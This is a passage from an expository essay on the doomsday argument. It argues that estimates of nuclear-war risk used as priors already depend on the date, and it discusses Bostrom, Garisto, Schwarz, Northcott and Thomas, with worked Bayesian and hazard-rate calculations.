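# The Doomsday Argument, the Risk of Nuclear War and the Role of the Date

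## The doomsday argument and the prior it needs

The doomsday argument is a probabilistic argument about how long humanity will last. Everyone has a *birth rank*, their place in the order in which all humans are born. If humanity dies out within a few centuries, people alive now have fairly ordinary ranks. If it lasts for millions of years and spreads through the galaxy, people alive now are among the first tiny fraction of all humans. According to the argument, being born so early would be surprising, which is a reason to think an early end is more probable than the known dangers alone would suggest.

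The doomsday argument starts from an estimate of the probability of extinction that someone has already made by looking at the dangers, including nuclear war. It then raises that estimate by taking into account our place in history, given as a birth rank, a calendar year or the age of the world (the *date datum*). But the danger of nuclear war was nil in 1900 and is not nil now, so an estimate of it already depends on the date. The argument then uses the date again as if it were new evidence.

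The astrophysicist Brandon Carter had the idea first. Carter (2022), in *Doomsday Revisited*, recalled presenting it at a meeting in Cambridge some forty years earlier and leaving it unpublished. He had assumed that population grows exponentially, so that the dead are only about as numerous as the living, and on that assumption growth would have to stop abruptly within a few generations. He then learned from United Nations figures that the doubling time had been shrinking and that about ten times as many people had lived as were alive. This raised the likely number of future people to around a hundred billion. The philosopher John Leslie, who had heard rumours of Carter's idea, was the first to publish it, in 1989, according to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, also names two physicists. Richard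 Gott independently published a version in 1993, with a rule for predicting how long a thing will last from its present age, and H. B. Nielsen seems to have had the idea by 1981.

### Reasoning from a birth rank

The argument uses ordinary probability theory, which Bostrom illustrates with two urns. One holds ten balls and the other a million, numbered from 1 upwards, and the urns look the same from outside. Mr Simpson picks an urn by tossing a fair coin, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. Before the draw, the probability that he had the ten-ball urn was one half. This is the *prior*, the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence is taken into account. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Here it is one in ten for the small urn and one in a million for the large one. By Bayes' theorem, Simpson multiplies each prior by its likelihood and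 rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the *posterior*, the probability after the evidence is taken into account, which is 99.999% for the ten-ball urn.

Treating a birth rank like the number on a ball drawn from an urn takes a further assumption, because nobody drew us at random from the human race. The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) is the rule that one should reason as if one were a random member of the actual observers in one's reference class. Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* describes a hundred people, each in a separate cubicle. Ninety of the cubicles are blue on the outside and ten are red. Under SSA, someone inside who cannot see the colour should be 90% confident that their cubicle is blue. The *reference class* is the set of observers from which one treats oneself as a random sample. The usual choice is "all humans", but one could add Neanderthals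 or leave out remote descendants with three arms, and the answer may change.

Reasoning of this kind concerns *observer selection effects*, which are changes in what one should believe that come from the conditions under which an observer exists to have the evidence. Carter (2004), in *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, described them as a bias arising from "the observer's own particular situation in the world". Life on Earth is a simple example, which Carter used in 1983 and *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* goes through in detail. The only obviously habitable planet we have been able to observe has life on it. But we could not have started on a lifeless planet, so this observation does less to show that life is common than it might seem to.

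The doomsday argument is cancelled if we add the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), the rule that one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, compares SIA with SSA by imagining that God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. With SSA alone, you start at one half for heads and end at 99% for heads, since on tails you would have only a one in a hundred chance of being in those rooms. If you add SIA, you start at 99% for tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people, and your room number brings you back to one half. Olum defends SIA, while Leslie and Bostrom reject it, and the calculation that follows leaves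 it out.

### From 5% to 98%

Suppose that only two totals are possible. Either 200 billion humans will ever live (call this $H_1$) or 200 trillion will ($H_2$). Somebody looks at the dangers, ignoring birth rank for the moment, and gives $H_1$ a prior of 5% and $H_2$ a prior of 95%. These are Bostrom's numbers. Now the birth rank, $R$, comes in, and Bostrom puts it near 60 billion for people alive at the start of this century. Under SSA the chance of having any particular rank is one divided by the total, provided that the total is large enough to include it. So

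$$P(H_1\mid R)=\frac{\frac{1}{2\times 10^{11}}\times 0.05}{\frac{1}{2\times 10^{11}}\times 0.05+\frac{1}{2\times 10^{14}}\times 0.95}\approx 0.98.$$

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. The prior odds for the smaller total are 1 to 19. The rank is a thousand times more probable if the smaller total is correct, so the odds become 1000 to 19, a probability of about 98%.

The figure of 60 billion does not appear on the right-hand side and matters only in that it must lie below both totals. It now looks too low. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* puts births up to 2022 at about 117 billion, a rough number because no demographic data exist for more than 99% of human history. Using 117 billion instead of 60 billion leaves the posterior at 98%, but on the smaller total, 83 billion births remain instead of 140 billion. At the present rate of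 132 million births a year, given in Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?*, they would run out in about 630 years instead of more than a thousand.

The formula also favours the smallest total number of humans that the evidence allows, whereas informal statements of the argument often suggest that it favours the middle of history. Carter found some comfort about a third world war in his own version. He reasoned that the people caught up in such a catastrophe would be a minority, some ten billion against an expected hundred billion still to come, so we are probably not among them. Bayes' theorem with SSA gives no such comfort, because it lowers the probability of a hypothesis for having a large total but not for placing us among the very last humans. It raises the odds of a total of 120 billion, barely more than the births so far, against a total of 200 billion by a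 factor of five to three.

### Where the prior comes from

The 98% figure depends on the 5% prior. The argument supplies only the *doomsday shift*, which multiplies the odds by a thousand. The same shift raises a prior of 1% to 91%, 0.1% to 50% and 0.01% to 9%. Olum observes that the short-lived outcome becomes nearly certain unless its prior was around one in a thousand or lower. According to Bostrom, Leslie insisted that the conclusion depends on the prior in this way. Someone extremely confident of a long future may still be fairly confident after hearing the argument, and people can improve the odds by reducing the dangers, for instance through nuclear disarmament.

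The shape of the prior matters as well as its size. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* keeps the two totals and an even chance of each, but treats that even chance as an average over rival theories about what share of human-like species die early. Updating on one's birth rank changes one's confidence in each theory, which in turn determines the probability of early doom. A naive calculation from even odds puts that probability at 99.9%. It falls to 86% if the prior is spread evenly over all possible shares, to 66% if the prior is concentrated around one half, and to 95% or 97%, depending on the curve, if the prior is concentrated towards the extremes.

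The prior should cover more than two possible totals. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers an equal prior for every total from 1 up to $10^{100}$. After conditioning on the birth rank, the probability of each remaining total is proportional to one over that total. For a rank of 60 billion, this leaves only about a 4% chance that fewer than 200 trillion humans will ever live. The shift is very large, since the prior probability of so small a total was of the order of $10^{-86}$, but doom soon is still improbable. Nobody actually holds this prior, but the example shows that the size of the shift alone doesn't determine whether doom soon is probable.

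The prior therefore has to be estimated from the state of the world. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, and the doomsday argument raised his estimate to 40%. This multiplies the odds by about 13, much less than the factor of a thousand in Bostrom's example. He called the 5% a "guesstimate", though not an arbitrary one, and discussed nuclear war first among the dangers. He wrote that the Soviet Union's bombs remained after its collapse, that the risk of accidental war was perhaps higher than ever, and that nuclear weapons were spreading even to poor nations. He then turned to biological warfare, ozone loss, runaway warming and several more exotic disasters. Nuclear war still came first in the list of threats three years later in *Risking human extinction*, where Leslie (1999) allowed that humans may well have a good chance of surviving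 the next five centuries.

Those remarks about nuclear war describe 1996. A careful person writing in 1936 could not have made them, and one writing in 1962 would have made different ones. Bostrom raised a related difficulty. He wrote that for the argument to compel a sceptic, there should ideally be a situation in which the sceptic has all the real evidence about the dangers (his examples are germ warfare, asteroids and military nanotechnology) but no indication of his own birth rank. Bostrom thought it unclear whether anyone could conceive of such a situation. Population figures make it look even harder. PRB estimates that births had reached about 108 billion by 1950 and 114 billion by 2000, so a birth rank corresponds closely to a year. Someone who knows how many nuclear weapons exist and who holds them can therefore guess the year, and from it the rank.

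### Garisto's statement of the problem

In *How to Select Observers*, the physicist Robert Garisto (2020) calls it "a very strange thing to ask" whether the date should change the probability that our world will be short-lived. He says that answering would require listing every factor that affects that probability and then separating out the year, but "all of the factors are intertwined". He gives the example of nuclear war, where estimates of the probability usually rest on information about time. He takes it as certain that humanity's yearly chance of survival was lowest when nuclear weapons were new. He offers no evidence that those years were the worst, but his point requires only that the risk differ from year to year.

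He doubts the *separation assumption*, that everything bearing on humanity's survival except the date can go into a prior, with the date added afterwards. Anyone who uses the present risk of nuclear war to estimate the prior has already used the date. Someone who did not know the year would have to average over long periods without nuclear weapons. Learning the year would then give that person information about weapons as well as birth rank, so a likelihood of one divided by the total number of humans who will ever live would leave out some of the evidence.

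Garisto calls the assumption "somewhat unreasonable" but grants it to see what else a doomsday shift requires. He arrives at four conditions and finds that the shift does not occur without a set of assumptions like them.

1. Everything except the present age of the world fits into a prior, and that prior is a simple function of the world's total lifetime.
2. We are typical of observers throughout that lifetime, even in the question we are asking. Garisto points out that nobody before 1763 could have framed the question in terms of Bayes' theorem, and that "will our civilization last until the year 2500?" will be moot in 500 years. He would rather ask whether the world will last some multiple of its present age, which people could sensibly ask in any century.
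3. The world has a single true lifetime. There is one relevant Earth with one future, and the candidate lifetimes exclude each other. If short-lived and long-lived worlds all exist, an observer is more likely to be in a long-lived one to begin with, and that cancels the shift.
4. The prior falls as the lifetime grows. A flat prior with no upper limit leaves so much probability on enormous lifetimes that the shift washes out, much as it did with Schwarz's equal prior over totals. If the prior falls in proportion to one over the lifetime, the shift survives: the chance that a world 10,000 years old will reach 100,000 drops from near certainty to one in ten.

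Garisto finds only the falling prior reasonable. The effect of a failed condition depends on which one fails. If there are many Earths, or if the prior is flat, the calculation is still possible, but the date makes no practical difference to the answer. If the dangers cannot be estimated independently of the date, the calculation is impossible because it has no prior.

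## Risk estimates with the date left out

The separation assumption requires evidence about the dangers that is sufficient to estimate the risk but does not reveal the date. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom tells the reader to base the prior on the available empirical information and ignore birth rank for the moment. In the next chapter of his book, *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, he adds that choosing a prior poses no special problem for believers in the argument, because they should use the same one as people who reject it. Both groups have to assess the known threats and guess at the ones nobody has yet imagined. For example, he says, someone who feared for humanity during the Cuban missile crisis could not have made the danger go away by adding more hypotheses about enormous future populations.

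But the fear was reasonable because it was October 1962, so a believer who uses such an estimate as a prior is using one that already depends on the year. Mark Greenberg made a similar point in a 1999 review of Leslie's book for the London Review of Books. He wrote that people who use the argument work out the priors of "Doom Soon" and "Doom Delayed" from all the information they have, including how long humanity has already lasted. Both hypotheses therefore start from the present, when the person making the calculation is certain to be alive, whichever is true.

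Bostrom responds by replacing "soon" and "delayed" with fixed totals, 200 billion and 200 trillion, so that the hypotheses no longer change with the speaker. But the 5% given to the smaller total still depends on the year, because somebody chose it after looking at the dangers of their own time. They also considered only the time remaining, not humanity's whole lifetime.

### Evidence one has always had

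Anyone who considers the doomsday argument already knows their birth rank, at least roughly. But Bayes' theorem describes how to change one's mind on learning something new. If you are already certain of your rank $R$, then $P(R)=1$ and $P(H\mid R)=P(H)$, so the rank can't support any hypothesis $H$ about the future. Philosophers call this the *old evidence problem*, the problem of how to assign a probability as if one lacked evidence that one has long had. It comes up in ordinary science too. Astronomers had puzzled over Mercury's orbit for half a century before Einstein's theory of gravity explained it, yet they still count the orbit as evidence for the theory.

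Bostrom approaches the problem through Mr Simpson, who drew ball number 7 from one of two urns. Suppose Simpson looks at the ball and still says that the two urns are equally likely. He accepts Bayes' theorem and agrees that the coin was fair, but he denies that a 7 was more probable from the urn with ten balls than from the urn with a million. Bostrom would ask him what probability he would have given to number 7 before looking, had he known that the ball came from the ten-ball urn. If Simpson answers "one in ten", he has no excuse for using a different figure now. The question has a clear answer because we can easily imagine Simpson holding the ball before he looks at it.

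Sometimes a person in the imagined state of ignorance would also have extra information. In Bostrom's variant, a reliable person has told Simpson that any delay between drawing the ball and looking at it means that someone has rigged the draw to produce a 6 or a 7. If Simpson waits a minute before looking, he has evidence that the draw was rigged, so his beliefs during that minute don't show what he should think if he looks at once. In other cases it is unclear what being ignorant would involve. Bostrom asks what it would be like not to know whether there have ever been clouds in the sky. You might never have been outdoors, or you might suspect that the white things up there are cotton candy, and your other beliefs would differ between the two cases.

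The doomsday argument requires you to imagine not knowing your birth rank, and Bostrom adds two conditions. First, the probabilities in the argument, both the ordinary risk estimates and the chance of having a given rank, must be the ones you now think would be rational in that state. Second, what you know in that state, together with your birth rank, must include all the relevant information you have now.

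Bostrom tries out one candidate himself. Scientists report that humanity is either alone or one of a million similar species, and later evidence strongly favours the million. Simpson now has no idea of his rank among all observers. Then new evidence shows that humanity is alone, and he learns that his rank is about 60 billion. Bostrom rejects the candidate because Simpson knew all along that he was about the 60 billionth *human*. Simpson also knew what year it was, so the story doesn't remove the date from an estimate of the risk of nuclear war.

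### Three ways to lose the date

The mildest case is forgetting only the year. Bostrom (2001), in *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, suggested imagining someone who forgets their birth rank and is then told it by a reliable person. Forgetting only the year and the rank would not change someone's estimate of the risk of nuclear war, because they would still know which countries have the bomb, roughly how many warheads each has, and how the last few crises ended. But they could also work out the year from that knowledge, and so their birth rank to within a few per cent.

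Learning the exact year would then make almost no difference. The same number of people share the patient's knowledge of the arsenals whether 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, so any particular year is equally probable on both totals, and the factor of a thousand does not appear. Thomas (2021) similarly notes in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* that if early and late doom differ only in some future extinction event, you have already ruled out every rank incompatible with early doom, so learning your own rank should change little.

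A defender can reply that the shift should have come earlier, when the patient learned about the arsenals. Under SSA, if the total number of humans is a thousand times larger, a random human is a thousand times less likely to be one of the few billion who live with these particular arsenals. The arithmetic is right, but the 5% would then have to be an estimate made without knowing about the arsenals, and nobody estimates the risk of nuclear war that way.

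Suppose the patient forgets everything that reveals the year, including the warheads and who owns them, the size of the world's population, most technology, and the decades since 1945 without a nuclear war. The patient might still know the physics of fission and that people fight wars. As an invented example, suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is 1% for people born since 1950 and zero for everyone before them. About 9 billion of the 117 billion people born up to 2022 were born after 1950, so someone who thinks they could be any of the 117 billion has a 9 in 117 chance of living under the threat. They would put the risk for their own year at about 0.08%. If they then learned that the year is 2022, they would raise their estimate thirteenfold, to 1%, and the increase would have nothing to do with how many humans will ever live.

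The most radical step is to reason as if human history had not begun. We then don't know whether our species will discover fission, how many people there will be or how many states they will form, and we have no histories of similar species from which to estimate the risk of nuclear war. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) concede that it is "somewhat strange" to imagine not knowing one's own memories, so they instead describe a professor who writes a computer program to draw conclusions from its user's memories. If $N$ observers will ever exist, the professor cannot predict which of them the user will be. This makes the factor of $1/N$ easier to accept, but it doesn't give the professor a figure for nuclear war. The program has to work for a Sumerian scribe, a Soviet submarine officer in 1962 and someone living in the year 9000, so it would need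 a risk for every period. A single figure of 5% would be wrong for nearly all of its users.

### Forgetting that it is now

A defender can do better by keeping the facts and forgetting only which of them are current. Imagine a history of the world up to 2026 that records each year's arsenals, crises and births. Its reader has no idea whether they live during the first chapter, the last chapter or a thousand years after the book ends. This reader can estimate the risk of nuclear war in the century after 2026 as well as any analyst can, and still does not know their own birth rank. When they learn that it is 2026, they end up with the evidence that we have. (They would also have to believe that the book stopped at 2026 for some reason unrelated to them, or the last page would be a strong hint.)

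So it is possible to separate the information. Thomas similarly separates "neutral" hypotheses, which describe the world without indicating who or when one is, from those that locate a person in it. It remains uncertain whether the reader of the history should give the same 5% estimate as the analysts, who know that it is 2026.

Thomas's own example suggests that the reader should not. Suppose there is a known chance of one half that humanity ends early, after 100 billion people, and a chance of one half that it ends late, after 100 quadrillion. You learn that you are the 70 billionth. Thomas argues that your confidence in early doom should be one half *after* you learn this, because known chances should guide people who know where they are in the world, as people ordinarily do. It follows that before learning your rank you should have favoured late doom by a million to one. Thomas grants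 that this confidence looks ridiculous. But having almost no idea who or when you are looks ridiculous too, and he thinks we shouldn't worry much about surprising results in that state.

A believer in the doomsday argument assigns a risk of 5% for the reader of the history and 98% for the analysts. On Thomas's approach, the analysts keep their 5%, and the reader must be far more confident of a long future. Both accounts obey Bayes' theorem and use the same evidence, but they differ over whether the ordinary estimate belongs to someone who knows the date or someone who doesn't. The risk of nuclear war is not a known chance like a coin toss, so Thomas's rule does not settle the matter directly. Still, the analysts knew the year when they made their estimate. Anyone who wants to assign that estimate to someone who doesn't know the year needs a reason, and the instruction to "ignore birth rank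 for the moment" does not provide one.

### Schwarz's objections and a puzzle about a digit

In his 2024 blog post *Reasoning about doom*, Schwarz finds two more ordinary faults in the usual presentation. One is that it considers only two possible totals for the number of humans who will ever live. If he gives every total up to $10^{100}$ the same prior probability and updates on birth rank, a total of exactly 100 billion is only about as probable as the whole range from 100 trillion to 100 trillion and a thousand, and there is a 99.7% chance that we are in the first half of all humans. Schwarz admits that this may seem too optimistic, since half of all humans in any world are in the second half.

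Bostrom had already answered an earlier version of this objection by Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, he calls the equal prior highly implausible, because a total between 100 and 500 billion is surely much more probable than one in an equally wide band just above $10^{20}$. He adds that the shift is still large in Korb and Oliver's own example, where the total is equally likely to be any whole number of billions up to 2,048. Learning that one is the 60 billionth person lowers the expected total from about a trillion to 562 billion. This is a good reply, and the risk of nuclear war strengthens it. A serious risk of extinction in the coming century puts extra probability on totals only slightly above the number of people already born, which a flat prior does not. How much extra probability depends on the year in which someone makes the estimate.

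Schwarz also objects that birth rank is a small part of what we know. Suppose a population of bacteria has doubled every hour for several days and now stands at 100 million. You would expect it to keep growing for a while, so you would not treat every eventual total as equally probable. Humanity's growth is likewise evidence for a larger total. But we also know that this growth will slow down, and we know a great many other things, and Schwarz finds it "really hard to assess how it all adds up".

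Bostrom replies that a random sample remains random however much one learns about it. Simpson could examine his ball under an atomic force microscope, and the number 7 would be equally strong evidence. If you were unsure whether Sweden or the United States had more people, discovering that you were Swedish would be some evidence for Sweden, and learning your family tree or your employer would not weaken it. But Bostrom adds that extra information does matter if it bears directly on the hypothesis. Your family tree has no bearing on which country is larger, but the number of nuclear warheads does bear on how long humanity will last, and it is also closely tied to the date.

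Brewer and colleagues try to avoid choosing among pieces of evidence. They imagine a reasoner called Alice and include everything about her, birth rank and all, in the description of who she is. The probability of the evidence is then the chance that Alice exists, multiplied by the chance that a random draw from all humans would pick her. For a total of $N$ humans and a birth rank of $k$, this comes to

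$$P(\text{Alice exists and the draw picks her}\mid N)=\epsilon\times\frac{1}{N}\qquad\text{if } N\ge k,$$

and zero otherwise. Here $\epsilon$ is the tiny chance that the person born at rank $k$ has all of Alice's other properties. The factor of $1/N$ is still there, although nobody has held the rank back as a separate piece of evidence.

This is the best available answer to the objection that the doomsday argument ignores most of what we know, but it works as stated only if $\epsilon$ is the same for every $N$. Alice's memories include what she has read about nuclear weapons. If species that build such weapons early also tend to die out early, then the person at rank $k$ is more likely to have those memories in a world where $N$ is small, and $\epsilon$ varies with $N$. One can hold $\epsilon$ constant by putting what Alice knows about the weapons into the prior for $N$, which is the separation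 assumption again.

Schwarz then offers "Doom II", a version of the argument that he thinks he might teach instead. In it, we have built a device that will kill everyone if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and guarantee humanity's survival among the planets for millions of years if it is odd. Nobody has measured the digit, so it seems reasonable to give each possibility a probability of one half. But when we take our early birth rank into account under SSA, the digit is almost certainly even. If the total number of humans ever born is 100 billion in the even case and 100 trillion in the odd case, the probability that the digit is even is 99.9%.

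Doom II really has only two possible outcomes. The separation assumption causes no problems there, because the digit was the same in 1900 as it is today and knowing it would not help anyone work out the year. So if it is absurd to infer the digit from our birth rank, the reason cannot be that dates and dangers are linked. The obvious alternative is that a prior of one half is wrong for someone who does not know their place in history.

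A defender can accept the conclusion because we have no experience of digits that decide how many people will exist. A critic can say that the probability of one half is right for people who know when they live. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* explains what this would mean for a coin toss that decides between early and late doom. A person who knows that they are human but not their birth rank would have to think late doom a thousand times more probable than early doom. The digit is harder for the critic than the coin, because a digit of a physical constant has no objective chance of being even, and Thomas's rule concerns known chances. The puzzle would remain even if we had perfect estimates of nuclear risk for every year.

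### Northcott's asteroid

In *A dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, the philosopher Robert Northcott (2016) imagines a case in which we know the risk precisely. Astronomers discover a large asteroid and calculate a probability of 0.5 that it will hit Earth in a few days. No expert disputes the figure, and the only uncertainty comes from small errors in measuring the asteroid's path. An impact would certainly kill everyone, and nobody can prevent it. Northcott argues that the doomsday argument faces a problem whether or not it changes this probability.

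If the doomsday argument does change the 0.5, it overrides the astronomers' observations. Northcott holds that these observations replace any earlier estimate of the chance that humanity ends this week, which he calls *trumping*. If a few more hours of measurement moved the figure to 0.75, the new figure would trump the 0.5 in turn, and he sees no reason why a correction from the doomsday argument should survive when an earlier measurement does not.

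He then adds a second asteroid, which has a 0.5 chance of hitting Mars. A collision there would hardly affect humanity, so the doomsday argument would change the probability for Earth but not for Mars, although the physical evidence is the same in both cases. In a further variant, a single quantum event has two possible results, "Up", which destroys the Earth, and "Down", which spares it. Each has a probability of 0.5 according to well-confirmed physics. Adjusting that probability because of our birth rank would contradict a law of nature, or as Northcott puts it, would require us "to believe in miracles".

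Northcott thinks the doomsday argument would lower the probability of an impact, because he takes it to predict that humanity will last much longer than a few days. But Bayes' theorem with SSA raises the probability. Suppose that an impact would leave the total at 117 billion, and that if the asteroid misses, the total will be 200 billion or 200 trillion, with Bostrom's probabilities of 5% and 95%. The chance of an impact then rises from 50% to about 97%. Northcott's objection still applies, because telling the astronomers that an asteroid with even odds of missing will almost certainly hit is at least as hard to accept as telling them that it will probably miss.

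The other possibility is that the doomsday argument leaves the 0.5 unchanged. In Northcott's account of how this might happen, the argument first supplies a very low prior probability that humanity will end this week. After the sighting, that probability becomes $0.5\times 1$ for an impact plus $0.5\times$ the low prior for a miss, or just over 0.5. This agrees with the astronomers' estimate, which did not require the doomsday argument. The argument was interesting only because it was supposed to correct estimates based on ordinary evidence.

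In a toy calculation, Northcott combines the astronomers' estimate for the asteroid with the doomsday argument's. He treats the two as independent and weights each by the inverse of its variance, which favors the more precise one. The astronomers' estimate is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.001. If the doomsday estimate is 0.001 with the same standard deviation, the combined figure is about 0.25. If its standard deviation is 0.1, the astronomers' estimate gets 10,000 times the weight and the combined figure is 0.4999501. Northcott thinks the doomsday estimate is the less certain of the two, since it depends on the reference class and on future population growth. But he also insists that these calculations don't determine what we should believe, and that the right answer for the asteroid is 0.5 in every case.

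Northcott argues that if the astronomers were unsure of the probability but their best guess was still 0.5, it would be just as irrational to depart from it. Someone who has seen ten tosses of a coin knows less about its bias than someone who has seen a hundred, but both should base their estimates on the tosses they have seen. He extends this reasoning step by step to ordinary estimates of humanity's future, and challenges defenders of the Doomsday Argument to say at which step it becomes acceptable to depart from the evidence.

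A defender should answer with the case of Mr Simpson. A fair coin chose his urn, so the probability of one half was as precise as any probability can be. Ball number 7 still moved it to 99.999%, without breaking any law of nature. Further relevant evidence can change even a precise probability. Averaging two sources also misdescribes the doomsday argument, which supplies a likelihood that multiplies the odds, not a rival estimate. As for miracles, Bostrom stressed in his reply to Greenberg that SSA concerns rational confidence, not objective chance. The chance of "Up" can remain 0.5 while someone with more evidence is more confident than that, just as you can be sure that a coin landed tails after seeing it.

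This reply works only if birth rank is further evidence about the asteroid, as the ball was about the urn. Simpson set his probability at one half before he drew the ball, whereas the astronomers already knew what century it was when they calculated theirs. For that reason, Thomas would leave the astronomers' estimate at 0.5, and his rule also keeps the probability of the quantum event at 0.5. The rule gives the answer Northcott wants without relying on his claim that observations erase earlier opinions.

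### Applying the argument first

Northcott allows one possible defence of the doomsday argument, in which it sets our probabilities before we consider any empirical evidence. Leslie recommends the reverse order, estimating the dangers first. Northcott accepts that the order doesn't change the final numbers, but he thinks it matters philosophically. He objects to correcting a well-founded estimate on abstract grounds, whereas starting from an abstract prior and updating it on evidence is normal Bayesian practice. In the original asteroid case, the observations would still override the prior. If the empirical estimate were vaguer, the prior could keep some influence, and it could even be legitimate to assign different probabilities to the collisions with Earth and Mars.

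Northcott doubts that much of this influence would be left for humanity's actual future, because the evidence from evolutionary history, mass extinctions, wars and the prospects for settling other planets may together have swamped the initial prior. He admits that this is difficult to prove or disprove. Leslie had calculated that the doomsday argument could raise a 1% chance of early doom to 50% or even 99%. Northcott objects that, in calculating such figures, Leslie in effect assumed that the empirical estimate is no more certain than the doomsday one.

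A defender can point out that if birth rank favours the smaller total by a factor of a thousand, it still does so however much other evidence accumulates. The other evidence can overwhelm that factor only if it favours a long future by much more than a thousand to one. Brewer and colleagues make a related point about the last person alive after a catastrophe, who would know so much about past populations that a factor of $1/N$ could hardly change their estimate of those populations. We know far less about future populations, and nothing we know about nuclear weapons is thousand-to-one evidence of a long future.

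This way of avoiding the Doomsday Argument creates a bigger problem for estimates of nuclear war. A prior formed before any empirical evidence includes no information about arsenals, crises or states, so it cannot contain a risk of nuclear war. Bostrom's 5% was based on actual dangers, so it can no longer be the starting point. The information about the weapons has to come in later, together with the approximate date.

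Nuclear war lies somewhere between Northcott's two extremes. At one end is the asteroid, whose path astronomers can measure and whose effects he stipulates. Near the other end are estimates of extinction from AI. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), these have no historical precedent to draw on and range from 0% to almost 100%. For nuclear war, analysts can count warheads and study crises and false alarms since 1945, and published estimates draw on that record. But no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a war in which both used their arsenals, so nobody can calculate the frequency of such wars. It is also uncertain whether such a war would kill everyone, and the doomsday argument requires the probability of extinction, not just of war.

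The evidence behind the estimate matters more than its precision. An asteroid's path doesn't reveal how many people have ever been born, and neither does the digit in Doom II. In those cases, one can state the risk without using the date, then argue about whether birth rank should change it. This isn't possible when an estimate of nuclear risk relies on knowledge of today's arsenals, because that knowledge reveals the date.

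## Why the estimated risk of nuclear war depends on the year

A well-informed person estimating the chance of nuclear war in the next hundred years would give different answers in 1850, 1945 and 2026, for three reasons. The danger itself has changed, the evidence about it has changed, and "the next hundred years" covers different years depending on when someone says it. Any one of these can change the estimate while the other two stay fixed, so notation helps to keep them apart.

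### The hazard rate

The *hazard rate* of an event is the probability per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Let $h(s)$ be the hazard rate of nuclear war at time $s$. In a very short interval of length $ds$, the chance of avoiding war is $1-h(s)\,ds$. Getting through a long period means getting through every short interval in it, so we multiply these chances together. The probability of no war between $t_0$ and $t_1$ is then

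$$S(t_0,t_1)=\exp\left(-\int_{t_0}^{t_1}h(s)\,ds\right).$$

The chance of survival over a period depends only on the total hazard, so one year at a hazard rate of 10% lowers it as much as ten years at 1%. If the hazard rate is a constant $\lambda$, the chance of at least one war in $T$ years is $1-e^{-\lambda T}$. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, use this formula to show that a rate of 1% a year builds up to a 9.5% chance of war over a decade and 63% over a century. For this reason the cryptographer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, refuses to speak of "the probability of a nuclear war" without naming a period.

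*Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* points out that even a very low yearly risk makes catastrophe nearly certain over enough years, provided the risk does not decrease. If the hazard rate instead started at 1% a year and shrank by a fiftieth each year, the total hazard would never exceed 0.5, and there would be a 61% chance of avoiding nuclear war for ever.

### How the year affects an estimate

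Suppose that someone in year $t$, with evidence $E_t$, wants to know the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next $T$ years. They don't know the true hazard rate, so they average over the possibilities:

$$P_t=1-\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(-\int_{t}^{t+T}h(s)\,ds\right)\Bigm|E_t\right].$$

The estimated risk depends on the year because the year sets the limits of the integral and determines what evidence is available, and because the hazard rate $h$ varies from year to year. If the hazard rate were known and constant, the risk would depend only on the length of the period.

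Baum and colleagues explain the changes in $h$ by comparing a nuclear-armed state's inclination to use its weapons with the threshold that inclination must cross before it does. Wars, crises and false alarms raise the inclination. The threshold depends on the attitudes of the leaders, the strength of the norm against nuclear use, and technology, such as low-yield nuclear weapons, which may lower it. Outsiders know neither level exactly, so they can only give a probability that the inclination will cross the threshold. Baum and colleagues add that the risk may be unusually great even under a dovish president with a high threshold, because another country has started a war.

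The evidence can change long after the danger has passed. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and most of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. They did not know that Soviet forces on the island also had battlefield nuclear weapons, a fact that came out only in 1992. Robert McNamara, defence secretary during the crisis, later said that the invaders "almost surely would have been met by nuclear fire". In 2002 a report revealed that a Soviet submarine captain, under attack from American destroyers, had ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo before another officer calmed him.

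Hellman argues that such discoveries should make us revise the estimates people gave at the time. The revisions can raise or lower those estimates, since Baum and colleagues also cite an account in which the submarine was never close to firing. Someone estimating the danger of 1962 would therefore have had good reason to give different figures in 1963, 1993 and 2007.

### An example with two hazard rates

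Suppose, purely for illustration, that the hazard rate was 2% a year from 1945 to 1962 and has been 0.5% a year since, counting only wars after the bombing of Japan. The probability of reaching 2026 without one is

$$\exp\left[-(17\times0.02+64\times0.005)\right]=e^{-0.66}\approx0.52.$$

The average hazard rate over these 81 years is $0.66/81$, or 0.81% a year. This rate understates the risk in 1950 by more than half and overstates the risk today. It gives a 33% chance of war in the next fifty years, when the true figure is 22%.

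If the rate stays at 0.5% after 2026, someone who knew the whole history of the hazard rate, past and future, would give these answers in different years:

| Year of the estimate | Hazard rate at that time | Chance of war in the next hundred years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1800 | 0 | 0 |
| 1850 | 0 | 10% |
| 1900 | 0 | 41% |
| 1945 | 2% | 53% |
| Late 1962 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 2026 | 0.5% | 39% |

There was no danger of nuclear war in 1900, but in this example the century that followed was slightly more dangerous than the one that begins in 2026, because it included the years from 1945 to 1962. No actual person in 1900 had the evidence to know this.

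The average of 0.81% would be right only for someone who knew both hazard rates but had no idea which year between 1945 and 2026 it was. Learning the year would raise their estimate to 2% or lower it to 0.5%.

### The danger from 1945 to 2026

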